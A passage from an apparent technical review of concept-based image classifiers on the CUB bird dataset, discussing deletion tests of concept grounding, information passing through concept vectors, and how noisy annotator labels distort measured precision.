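The middle two columns come from subtracting the published differences. The CEM's scores fell by only 0.034 when the part in the concept's name disappeared, and by almost as much when an unrelated part did, but its species prediction changed in about a fifth of cases. Someone who reads only the scores would see little reason for the changed predictions. The effect of the missing part probably reached the label predictor through the vectors.

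The sizes of the falls can't be compared directly between the two models, because BagNet-33's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the models used different networks, image crops and sets of photographs. Probabilities close to 1 can also hide large changes in the raw score. If a raw score falls from 6 to 3, σ gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.953, a fall of only 0.045. Comparisons within each model are more reliable, and they show that the CEM's scores responded almost no more to the right part than to other parts.

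BagNet-33's larger fall is also weaker evidence of grounding than it appears, because its scores fell by 0.755 when the blurred part was on the head but by only 0.135 for other parts. With blurring, as with all deletion tests, a network may react to the unusual picture as well as to the missing part.

Whether a score should fall at all when the named feature is hidden is also debatable. A birdwatcher who recognises a male cardinal by its face can correctly say that its tail is red without seeing the tail, and under species-level labels a model is right to do the same. The score is acceptable if it means "this species has a red tail", but misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the model detected a red tail in the image.

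Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly. All their results come from one dataset, so the figures may not hold for other datasets. Like Espinosa Zarlenga, they accept that some extra information can be benign, but they argue that researchers should find its source before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

### What noisy labels mean for precision

Measured precision on CUB depends on the annotators as well as the model. Panousis and Marcos call the image-level labels behind their Clarity score "gold-standard", but one crowdworker's judgement is less reliable than that term suggests. If annotators mark 80% of the features that are present and 2% of those that are not, a model whose active concepts are all present has a measured precision of 0.80. A model with only half of its active concepts present has a measured precision of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.41. The noise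 lowers both values and reduces the difference between the models from 0.50 to 0.39, but it does not change their order.

The ranking is less reliable if the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. A predictor trained on CUB's labels can learn that annotators tend to call a certain brown "red", and repeating that mistake will raise its precision. CLIP was not trained on these labels, so it does not get this benefit. Small differences in precision between the two kinds of model therefore mean little, but patterns in the annotators' mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54 against 0.15.

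The 82% agreement between the two sets of labels can't be used to correct for labeling errors, because some disagreements reflect real differences between birds of the same species. Estimating the error rate would require several people to label the same photographs independently.

Precision would not test grounding even with perfect labels, because a "red tail" score that responds to the face counts as correct whenever the tail is red. With the existing labels, a guess about a hidden part can also count as correct. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' examples, an annotator marked body and tail concepts although only the bird's head was visible. CUB records which body parts are visible in each photograph, so researchers could at least calculate precision separately for concepts whose part is in view.
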